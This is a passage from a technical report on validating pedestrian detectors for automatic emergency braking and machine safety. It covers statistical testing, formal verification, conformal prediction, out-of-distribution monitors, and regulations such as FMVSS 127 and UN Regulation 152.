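The overall figure doesn't show the poor result in fog. But with only 22 people in fog, the true recall there could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, even if their outcomes were independent. The method's average over situations is also 65.3%, but its stated uncertainty is 21 times that of the pooled figure because it includes uncertainty about rare situations and about how often they occur.

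Testers save effort mainly because they can see which conditions to test next. If 1% of encounters happen in fog, a failure rate of 1 in 200 there would use up half of an overall allowance of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters. Testers can rule out a higher rate in fog with 600 failure-free encounters, but they would need about 60,000 random encounters to get that many by chance. They still need about 59,000 failure-free trials in clear weather to show that failures there stay within the other half of the allowance.

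When data are scarce, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. The dataset contained one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, and the formula gives an estimated recall of 33%. The data don't support that number, and the method marks it as highly uncertain. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has the weaknesses of any list of conditions, that failures may cluster within a situation, and that old observations count as much as new ones.

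### Two sensors in the same fog

Adding a second sensor can greatly reduce the testing required if the two sensors miss people independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians, and the car brakes when either detects one. Testers could establish each 1% rate with only 300 failure-free encounters. They could then multiply the rates to get a joint miss rate of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, but this multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent.

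To see the size of the error, suppose that 2% of encounters happen in fog, and that each sensor misses 40% of pedestrians in fog and 0.2% in clear weather.

| | Share of encounters | Each sensor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| Fog | 2% | 40% | 16% |
| Overall | 100% | 1.0% | 0.32% |

The real joint miss rate is 0.32%, 32 times the product of the two overall rates. Nearly all the joint misses happen in fog, so tests in clear weather would not reveal them. Even the 16% assumes that the sensors miss people independently within fog. If they missed the same people, for instance because some stood in denser fog, the overall joint miss rate would be 0.8% and the second sensor would add little.

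The benefit also depends on how the system combines the sensors. SMIRK brakes only if both the radar and the camera detect a pedestrian. With the miss rates in the table, this design would miss about 1.7% of pedestrians, more than either sensor alone, but it would raise fewer false alarms. Testers therefore need to measure the sensors together, in conditions likely to affect both.

### After a software update

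Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant updates, such as further training or a change of threshold, because evidence about one version may not hold for the next. A developer who needs 30,000 failure-free encounters and updates the detector every month would have to collect 30,000 new ones each month, unless some of the old evidence still applies.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from an old version carries over to a new one if assessors have some confidence that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers.

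| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the old version's assessment started from 90% confidence in the engineering goal, while the new version's rests only on the comparison with the old. Assessors who can directly justify 90% confidence for the new version would do better to start again and drive 69 million miles.

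The fifty networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained differed so much on pixelated images that assessors have little basis for near-certainty about a retrained network. Assessors could be much more confident in a small correction to conventional code, which engineers can inspect line by line.

Evidence also loses value when the surroundings change, even if the software doesn't. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios would replace only about 120 summer scenarios, and further winter driving would add little.

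When developers replace a detector, recordings from earlier tests remain more useful than the results. Developers can run the new detector on the images from all 30,000 earlier encounters and count its misses, provided they didn't train it on those images. However, this can't show how the car would have behaved after braking differently.

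## Mathematical guarantees and monitors that run during use

A test of 30,000 encounters without a failure contains only a tiny fraction of the images a camera could record. Mathematical methods can extend a claim beyond the recorded images by proving something about every input in a defined set or by limiting how often errors occur. Runtime monitors can show when the system is operating in conditions that its evidence doesn't cover. All of these methods depend on assumptions that somebody has to check with data.

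### Proving a property for a whole set of inputs

Formal verification of a neural network needs the trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the output must have. A program then tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output with that property, or to find a counterexample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe local robustness as the most widely studied property. A classifier is locally robust at an image x₀ if it assigns the same category to every image x within a stated distance ε:

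if distance(x, x₀) ≤ ε, then category(x) = category(x₀)

The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image can take five whole-number settings. That leaves 5³⁰⁷² images to cover, which is too many for any program to try.

The program instead calculates bounds. In interval bound propagation, it replaces each input with a range and works out the range of each result, layer by layer. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that both lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and difference, and the next adds these two results:

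a = x₁ + x₂, between −2 and 2

b = x₁ − x₂, between −2 and 2

a + b, between −4 and 4

The true range of a + b is only −2 to 2, because the sum equals 2x₁. Plain intervals overestimate this range because they allow a and b to both be 2, which can't happen, and this kind of error grows with the depth of the network. A method called CROWN keeps a linear formula in terms of the original inputs, so it finds the exact range here. It can therefore prove that the sum stays below 3, which plain intervals can't do.

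Many networks also contain a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input x to this step lies between −1 and 3, no single linear formula describes the output, so the program bounds it from above with the line ¾(x + 1) and from below with another line. These bounds are always valid but can be too loose to prove a true property, in which case the program returns "unknown". A complete verifier splits the problem into a case where x is negative and one where it isn't, and uses tighter bounds for each. Fifty steps whose inputs could be either negative or positive can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, so verifiers often run out of time.

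### How large a vision network the tools can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Three solved all 186 problems about small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as an aircraft's position and speed.

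Networks that process images are much harder to verify. One set of 200 problems concerned two networks that sort 32 × 32 images into 100 categories. With a limit of 100 seconds per problem, the best tool proved robustness in 127 cases, found counterexamples in 33 and left 40 unsolved. The set excluded images that a simpler method could already handle, so the 80% solve rate doesn't apply to ordinary images.

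The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, had 138 million parameters and took photographs with 150,528 values, but some of the problems set for it allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers, a newer type of network, had just two or three layers and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. YOLO, the one well-known detector, used a much smaller network than usual and took images of 52 × 52 pixels. Shrinking a frame 480 pixels high to that size would leave a 20-pixel-tall pedestrian about two pixels tall.

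*LipSSD* (2026), a study of robust detectors, concludes that formal verification isn't yet applicable to large detection models and datasets. Better bounds are helping with small models and datasets. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a method that beats strong verifiers without splitting the problem into cases, but the tests use handwritten digits and small photographs. Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor to verify a network with a single very wide hidden layer. Splitting the calculation between two processors halved that figure, but the same technique made the bounds far looser in deeper networks.

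Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, at the cost of ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks of one design, CNN-7:

| Test images | Permitted change to each pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
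|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2 of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1 of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

A braking system built on such a network would resist small changes to the image but misidentify many unaltered objects.

Median smoothing runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each box coordinate, which limits how far a small change to the image can move the box. It does not require analysing the network's layers. *LipSSD* notes that such methods are hard to use where delay is critical, as in emergency braking.

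The verifiers themselves contain errors. In the competition's main track, the organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, which solved more than 3,000 problems, and 94 from the tool in fourth place. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Why a small pixel distance does not describe fog

Fog can raise the brightness of a dark coat from 40 to 140, which is fifty times a permitted change of 2. Increasing the permitted change, ε, doesn't solve the problem. If a photograph of an empty road and the same photograph with a pedestrian added differ by at most 80 at every pixel, the image halfway between them is within 40 of both. A network that distinguishes the two photographs therefore can't be robust at a distance of 40 around both, let alone 100.

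A new pose causes a similar problem. When a pedestrian lifts an arm, only a few pixels change, but they change a lot. Meanwhile, the images within a small distance of the original include countless patterns of faint noise that no camera would produce.

Verifiers can do better if engineers describe the change by a physical quantity. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel with a grey value, with t as the density of the fog:

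new value = (1 − t) × old value + t × grey

A verifier could then check every density from 0 to 0.3. The proof would apply only to this formula, which leaves out how real fog thickens with distance and scatters light from headlamps. The competition includes a problem set of this kind, in which the camera moves relative to an indoor object and the images are 32 × 56 pixels. A typical movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 70 km/h covers in about half a microsecond.

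Local robustness also doesn't mean that the answer is right. A detector that misses a pedestrian, and still does so after every small change to the image, is locally robust. A proof for 10,000 test images covers only those images and small changes to them, so engineers still need a representative sample to estimate how often local robustness holds in new scenes.

### Limiting the error that reaches the controller

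Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a pedestrian, but engineers can specify how far a reported distance may be from the true one. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use perception contracts, which bound the perception error that a controller can tolerate. For every true state of the car and its surroundings, the contract lists the perception outputs it allows. It has to meet two conditions:

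- Conformance: in every covered state and environment, the actual output is one that the contract allows.
- Correctness: whichever allowed output the controller receives, its action keeps the car in a set of safe states.

Suppose the contract allows the perception system an error of 3 metres. When the true gap to the car ahead is 30 metres, the system may report anything from 27 to 33, and the controller has to brake in time even if it receives 33. Engineers can use a model of the car's motion and the controller to prove that the car will brake in time if the error stays within 3 metres. Whether the error stays within that limit depends on the neural network and the weather, so they normally have to support that claim with data.

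The true gap is unknown while the car is driving, so software by Miao and colleagues uses the contract to work out which true states could have produced the reported value, then passes the riskiest one to the controller. A report of 33 metres could come from a gap between 30 and 36 metres, so the car behaves as though the gap were 30. Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if three assumptions hold: the perception system conforms to the contract, the controller would be safe with perfect perception, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

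Miao and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that followed another vehicle and kept to its lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with a real vehicle detector and lane detector it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. It didn't make the car overly cautious, as journeys took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

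In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state lay outside the range that the software had calculated. The team had trained a network on about 5,000 simulated examples to estimate this range, and nothing guaranteed that the range would always be wide enough. On separate test data, it contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the other 8.8% of cases were spread evenly over time, a system with ten outputs a second would break the contract almost once a second. A single break need not cause a crash, but the proof does not apply when the contract is broken.

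The benefit also differed between controllers, although the detectors were the same. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one steering controller, 12 with another and six with a third. Each controller moves the car differently, so the camera gets different views, which may explain part of the difference. Engineers who replace the controller therefore need to check the contract again.

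Missed objects are particularly difficult to handle. If the contract allows the detector to report a clear road when a vehicle is 40 metres ahead, the controller must treat every report of a clear road as possibly wrong at that distance, so the car has to drive slowly enough to stop within 40 metres.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Calibration adjusts a detector's scores so that people can read them as probabilities, using labelled detections that developers kept out of training. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency:

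P(object is real, given score s) = s

To check whether confidence scores match how often detections are correct, testers group detections with similar scores. If 200 detections score about 0.9 and 150 of them are correct, the score is 15 percentage points too high, and developers can map 0.9 to 0.75. The average gap across all groups, weighted by the number of detections in each, is the expected calibration error.

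Even a perfect match holds only on average. Of those 200 detections, 100 might come from daytime scenes with 95 real objects, and 100 from night scenes with 55. The corrected score of 0.75 is then too low by day and too high at night. The match can also disappear on a new camera, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their models for eye disease. Calibration also does not account for pedestrians the detector misses, because only reported boxes have scores.

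### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range or a set of answers instead of a single answer, with a guaranteed rate of containing the true one. It works with any trained model. The usual version, split conformal prediction, also needs n labelled calibration cases that played no part in training, and an error rate α that the user chooses. For the distance to a pedestrian, the steps are:

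1. Choose a measure of error, such as the absolute difference between estimated and true distance.
2. Compute this error for all n calibration cases and sort the results from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call the k-th smallest error q.
4. For each new pedestrian, report the estimated distance plus or minus q.

The guarantee is:

P(true distance lies in the reported range) ≥ 1 − α

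Suppose the errors in nine calibration cases are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.5 metres, and the user accepts an error rate of 20%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the system uses the eighth smallest error, 2.0 metres, as its margin. For a pedestrian at an estimated 30 metres, it reports 28 to 32 metres. The method works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, so it has an 80% chance of being among the first eight. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration cases. With fewer, k is larger than the number of cases, and the only valid range is infinitely wide.

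The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, though the ranges will be wide. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally probable. Nine calibration frames of one pedestrian and a new frame of someone else in another street don't meet this requirement.

Coverage is an average over calibration sets and new cases, and it doesn't promise anything about one scene. If 95% of scenes are clear and 5% foggy, a system can reach 90% overall with very poor coverage in fog:

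0.95 × 93% + 0.05 × 33% ≈ 90%

Engineers can calibrate separately for fog, but they then need enough foggy cases for a usable range.

For bounding boxes, the same procedure can supply a margin to add to each side so that the enlarged box contains the true one at the chosen rate. In 2023, Andéol and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the detection of railway signals, together with conformal risk control, which limits the expected value of a chosen error rate. Both methods suit the task because a system that reads a signal needs the whole signal inside the box. Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that the calibration and test images came from one dataset. The work therefore doesn't establish that the guarantee would hold for a different camera, season or railway line. A margin also can't help with a signal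 the detector missed.

### Carrying a guarantee into rain or another city

The vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 requires engineers to evaluate triggering conditions, which are specific scene conditions that can set off a hazardous reaction. Patel and Jung tested whether an uncertainty threshold chosen in one condition still meets its performance target in another.

The detector combined four networks that find cars in lidar data. It used two measures of uncertainty, which were how much the networks' boxes disagreed and how low their average confidence score for a car was. If three networks gave scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth found nothing, the second measure would be 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.4. The system rejected any detection whose uncertainty was above a threshold. The target was for wrong detections to make up at most 1% of the accepted ones in a frame, averaged over frames. A method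 called Learn then Test chose the threshold so that the target would hold with 95% probability, provided that new data resembled the data used to choose it.

When the team counted each frame as an independent unit, some thresholds failed after a transfer. A threshold for box disagreement chosen on nuScenes exceeded the 1% limit on KITTI in all five random divisions of the data. That transfer also involved a separately trained detector, so the change of location may not be the only cause. No transfer between clear weather and rain violated the 1% limit. But at a 10% limit, with a threshold chosen in clear weather, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17% in rain.

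A common measure of monitor quality, the area under the ROC curve, did not show this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, and it was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain. Wrong detections had become more common and were spread differently over the frames, but neither change affects this measure.

Thresholds that met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A frame with no accepted detections counts as free of errors, so a system can meet the target by reporting almost nothing. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second target for missed objects.

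Frames from one recording aren't independent, so these results overstate the evidence. If each recording counts as one unit, showing that a threshold meets the 1% limit takes at least 299 recordings to select the threshold and another 368 to test it, even if none contains an accepted error. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings. Counted this way, only five of 240 comparisons were conclusive, all at the 10% limit. Two widely used collections are therefore too small to show that the 1% limit is met in any of the conditions tested.

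### Recognising unfamiliar input

A guarantee may lapse when conditions change, so the system needs a way to detect the change. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to illustrate three problems. A Chinese sign is outside the operating conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within them but may hardly appear in the training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign that appears often in those images. A monitor that compares new images with the training data can flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but not the third, because it resembles the training data.

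An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is. The score might be the distance between the network's internal representation of the image and those of the training images, or the disagreement between several networks. Engineers set a threshold, for example the score that 95% of familiar images fall below. When a score exceeds the threshold, the system switches to a fallback such as slowing down, ignoring the detection or asking a person to take over.

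The threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5% as long as the familiar images seen during use resemble those used to set it. The detection rate has no such guarantee, because nobody knows the distribution of all unfamiliar images.

The SMIRK results described earlier give a rough estimate of both rates. Its monitor removed about 93% of the false boxes within 80 metres and about 2% of the correct detections, though the lost correct detections were concentrated on the construction worker. In the lidar study, a threshold chosen at the 10% limit rejected about 92% of wrong detections on nuScenes and 75% on KITTI. Both monitors filtered detections that the system had already made, so these rates don't show how well either could warn of a missed person.

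False alarms matter more when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. In a million frames, it raises 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. At ten frames a second, a car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can require several alarms in a row, but this delays the response and may not filter out false alarms, which tend to persist from frame to frame.

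### Who checks the monitor?

A monitor is another component that can fail, often for the same reasons as the detector. Both may use the same camera and the same training images. The most useful figure for safety is therefore the share of the detector's own failures that pass without an alarm:

unflagged failure rate = detector's failure rate × share of its failures without an alarm

If a detector fails in 1% of encounters and the monitor misses 5% of those failures, one encounter in 2,000 produces an unflagged failure. If the monitor misses half of them, the rate is one in 200. Testers can't tell which case applies from a high detection rate on a standard collection of strange images. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 5% of failures, they need about 60 independent detector failures, and the monitor must flag all of them. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting that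 many takes about 6,000 encounters.

Engineers can reduce shared failures by using different sensors. A rain sensor or a radar doesn't depend on the camera's training images, and a simple device that measures one physical quantity is easier to test than a second neural network. This approach is convincing for rain, darkness or a dirty lens, but weaker for an unfamiliar object on a clear day, which no weather sensor will detect, and for dense fog that degrades camera and lidar together. Patel and Jung add that if the system uses a rain sensor to choose a threshold, the sensor's errors have to count towards the permitted failure rate. They also consider a single threshold that passes the test in every listed condition. The system then needs no sensor to identify the condition, but it keeps fewer correct detections in easy scenes.

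A conservative fallback can reduce the harm from remaining errors. A car that slows down whenever visibility is doubtful has more time to stop if an alarm is late or missing. Hodge and colleagues say developers should plan the response to alerts before deployment: what the system does immediately, how people assess the effect of the alert, and how they correct the cause.

### When declining to decide is unsafe

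A fallback works best when one action is safe in nearly every situation, as stopping usually is for a machine near a worker. An emergency braking system has no such option. When SMIRK's monitor rejects a detection, the car keeps going, but braking after every rejection would bring back the danger of needless braking. Handing control to the driver may take longer than the few seconds available. Withholding fire usually protects the people in a weapon's view, but it leaves residents exposed when the weapon is defending their town against missiles.

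In such cases, designers have to weigh the two errors against each other. With p as the probability that a pedestrian is there, braking causes less expected harm when:

p × harm of not braking for a pedestrian > (1 − p) × harm of braking needlessly

If failing to brake for a person is nine times as harmful as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability that a person is there exceeds 10%. This rule needs a well-calibrated probability, and calibration is least reliable on the unfamiliar inputs that triggered the monitor's alarm. Designers can avoid some of these choices by making the car slow down as conditions get worse, before it has to decide about a particular person.

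## Detecting people on roads and near machines

Road-safety law requires the whole car to avoid hitting a dummy, and not to brake in a few harmless scenes, but it seldom sets a minimum recall for the detector. Factory safety rules often don't require machines to recognize people, because many machines can safely stop for anything that comes close.

### The American braking standard

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which sets minimum performance requirements for automatic emergency braking in cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg. Most new cars already had the technology by then. Twenty carmakers had fitted it to at least 95% of their vehicles by the end of 2023, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs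 automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

The legal text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires pedestrian braking to operate between 10 and 73 km/h. The car must warn the driver and then brake without touching the mannequin in any of these tests:

| Mannequin | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 | Day and dark |
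| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 | Day |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult standing with their back to the car | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the road, away from the car, at 5 km/h | 10–65 | Day and dark |

"Day" means at least 2,000 lux, and "dark" means at most 0.2 lux. Testers run the dark tests once with low beams and once with high beams.

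In the child test, at the tightest permitted spacing, the child comes into view about 1.6 seconds before reaching the middle of the car's path. A car doing 50 km/h is then about 22 metres away and needs about 11 metres to stop under hard braking. That leaves the system roughly 0.8 seconds to detect the child, decide to brake and build up pressure in the brakes.

The standard uses the child mannequin only in daylight. The eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested did worst on children at night, missing 63% of them, and the standard doesn't test that combination. It also has no test between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a range that includes dusk and lamp-lit streets. In the reflective-clothing experiment, one car slowed more for some outfits in complete darkness than under street lighting, so passing at both ends of the range doesn't guarantee good performance in between. The tests also exclude rain,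 fog and dirty sensors.

Two further tests check for needless braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and then between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. The tests take place in daylight and include nothing that resembles a person. They are also run above 73 km/h, the speed up to which the car must brake for pedestrians. A car whose pedestrian braking switches off at higher speeds could therefore pass even if its detector regularly mistook posters and shadows for people at town speeds.

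### A strict pass mark and a disputed date

The standard allows no failed runs. A car that touches the mannequin in 1% of runs would have an 18% chance of at least one contact in 20 runs. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they need a failure rate well below 1% to be confident that a government test won't contradict their certification. They also have a reason to test the whole speed range, because testers may choose any speed within it.

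Whether current cars can meet the standard is disputed. The main carmakers' association sued in January 2025, calling the rule practically impossible with available technology. Its best-known objection is to the requirement that cars stop for a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h, not to the pedestrian requirements. Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* reports that four of the five cars in NHTSA's 2023 tests failed at least two scenarios, while the smallest and lightest passed them all. Teledyne FLIR sells thermal cameras and benefits if ordinary sensors look inadequate. Still, one car's success would show that at least some cars can pass the tests, though not that every model can do so reliably.

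The legal deadline for light vehicles to meet the automatic emergency braking standard is 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. NHTSA kept that deadline in November 2024, when it corrected an error in the child test and rejected most of the industry's other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the dates to 2031 and 2032. The change is still a proposal open for public comment, although NHTSA's announcement is headlined *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

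NHTSA bases its proposal to delay automatic emergency braking requirements partly on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on needless braking. In the notice quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worries that carmakers may be unable to certify some vehicles and would then have to stop selling them. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group finds the decision odd while the same department is speeding up the release of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

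Buyers will get some information sooner, because NHTSA plans to add pedestrian braking to its consumer ratings starting with 2027 models, a year later than first planned (Federal Register, 2025).

### UN Regulation 152 and the missing night test

Europe, Japan and many other countries use UN Regulation 152, under which an authority approves each type of car before sale. The European Union has required automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists on all new cars since July 2026. In the pedestrian test, a dummy crosses at 5 km/h in front of a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. The car must avoid the dummy at lower speeds, but near 60 km/h it only has to slow down before impact.

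The regulation also tolerates some failures. Testers run each scenario twice and may repeat it once if a run fails, while failed runs may not exceed 10% of the total. A car that fails 10% of its runs at random has about a 97% chance of passing a given scenario:

0.9² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9² ≈ 0.97

The limit on total failures lowers the car's chance of passing the whole programme. Under the American rule, the same car would have only an 81% chance of passing two runs of one scenario.

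Regulation 152 requires manufacturers to show the approval authority that the system avoids braking where a driver would see no danger. Their evidence can cover more situations than the two American scenes, but the result depends on what the manufacturer presents and how closely the authority examines it.

Pedestrian tests under Regulation 152 require at least 2,000 lux, so a car can be approved without being tested in the dark. Manufacturers may not switch emergency braking off at night, but the regulation sets no performance requirement for night-time. In September 2025, Germany proposed work on this gap, based on research by its federal highway institute, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025). Germany and Japan then proposed a working group, which first met in April 2026.

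According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the November 2026 meeting in Tokyo, the AEBS informal working group agreed that night tests for pedestrians are a priority and discussed light levels, scenarios and dummies. It aims to have the amended rules in force in September 2028, with a transition until 2030 or 2031. That timetable looks optimistic, because under GlobalAutoRegs' earlier *Draft work plan for the new AEBS informal working group* (2026), the group would not submit its formal draft until September 2028.

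A separate proposal would clarify how hard a car must brake. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) gives the minimum braking demand as 5.0 m/s². At that deceleration, a car would need about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. With low beams, this may leave the detector little distance in which to find a person in dark clothes.

### Germany ranks life above property

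Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act sets rules for situations where a car can't avoid every collision, which neither braking standard does. Parliament added it in 2021, following principles that a government ethics commission set out in 2017. It applies to vehicles that drive without a human driver in approved areas. Such a vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

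To follow the ranking, a vehicle has to tell people from things. If it mistakes a person for a bin, it could hit the person to avoid a parked car. The Act doesn't specify how likely it must be that an object is a person before the priority applies. If there is a 10% chance that a shape on the road is a person, swerving into an empty parked car may be right. The choice is harder when swerving also endangers the passengers.

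The simplest way for designers to satisfy the ban on weighing personal characteristics is to give the planning software a single class, "person". Testers still need to record age and sex to find out whether the detector misses children more often than adults. A detector that does so exposes children to more risk, even though it doesn't weigh their lives below adults' in the sense of the Act, which concerns choices between people in danger. Testing the planning software alone would not reveal this risk.

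### Machines that stop for anything

A laser scanner beside an industrial robot sweeps a beam across the floor and signals a stop if anything enters the protected zone, whether it's a worker, a pallet or a dropped jacket. The scanner can't mistake a person for an object because it doesn't classify what it detects.

The scanner is much easier to validate than a vision network. Manufacturers test it with cylinders of a set size, including very dark ones that reflect only 1.8% of the light. If the scanner reliably detects those, it will also detect a leg in ordinary trousers, whatever the person's age, posture or clothing style. A vision network has no equivalent worst case, because a pedestrian can be large and well lit but still unlike anything in the training images.

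Engineers can also calculate how large the zone must be. The international standard ISO 13855 uses a formula of this form for a person walking towards a machine:

minimum distance = 1.6 m/s × (sensor's response time + machine's stopping time) + supplement

The supplement allows for a person reaching over or past the edge of the zone. If the scanner responds in 0.1 seconds and the machine stops in another 0.4, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. With a supplement of 1.2 metres, the zone must begin 2 metres from the danger. Engineers can measure both times repeatedly.

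A machine that has to approach things to do its job can't stop for every object. A wheel loader drives into heaps of gravel, and a forklift truck moves towards pallets all day. Makers of such machines therefore use cameras that recognise people, but these have most of the same problems as pedestrian detectors, such as crouching workers, partly hidden bodies, dust and unusual clothing.

Designers can limit how much depends on recognition where the layout allows it. A vehicle can slow down when its camera recognises a person ten metres away, and stop when a simpler sensor detects any object within two metres. If the camera misses the person, the simpler sensor still triggers the stop, provided the vehicle can halt from full speed within those two metres. The camera then mainly prevents abrupt stops and lost time.

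The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, requires autonomous mobile machinery either to work in an enclosed zone with protective devices around it or to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027.

The regulation also requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. This wording clearly covers a detector that keeps learning while in use. It is debatable whether it also covers a network whose parameters stay fixed after training, although that network's failures may be just as hard to predict. The regulation doesn't set a maximum miss rate for people, so the assessor still has to judge whether the manufacturer's miss rate and test images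 are adequate.

### What pedestrian braking has achieved

Crash records show that automatic emergency braking for pedestrians reduces crashes, but mainly where there is light. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that cars with the system had 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, and about 30% fewer pedestrian crashes that caused injury.

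The reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads in the dark, at dawn or at dusk. Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads in the dark, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. Each of these conditions contains fewer crashes than the whole dataset, so this doesn't prove that the effect was zero. The result for unlit roads agrees with the track tests, in which two of three cars usually hit the dummy at night. About three quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, so the average overstates the protection where people most need it.

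A larger American study found a smaller effect. PARTS, a partnership between the government and carmakers, reported in 2025 that pedestrian braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%. The two studies covered different crashes and different cars, and a system designed for pedestrians may do little for cyclists. Neither study could determine whether a car that hit someone had failed to detect the person, detected them too late, or braked without enough distance to stop.

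Investigators who examine crashes individually can sometimes tell why automatic braking did not start. A Finnish analysis of fatal crashes, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA*, found that it had started in only 2 of 75 cases. In 10 cases, the car lacked the necessary function, such as detection of crossing traffic, large animals or pedestrians. Six crashes happened outside the system's operating conditions, and in eight the driver's actions prevented it from braking. In 14, the system could not detect an oncoming vehicle.

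A collection of fatal crashes leaves out every encounter in which the car stopped safely, so it contains almost nothing but failures and situations the system was never designed for. The 3% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the brakes work. Analysts can use such cases to find missing functions, but they need a comparison group like Cicchino's to estimate how many crashes the systems prevent.

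### Waymo's crash record

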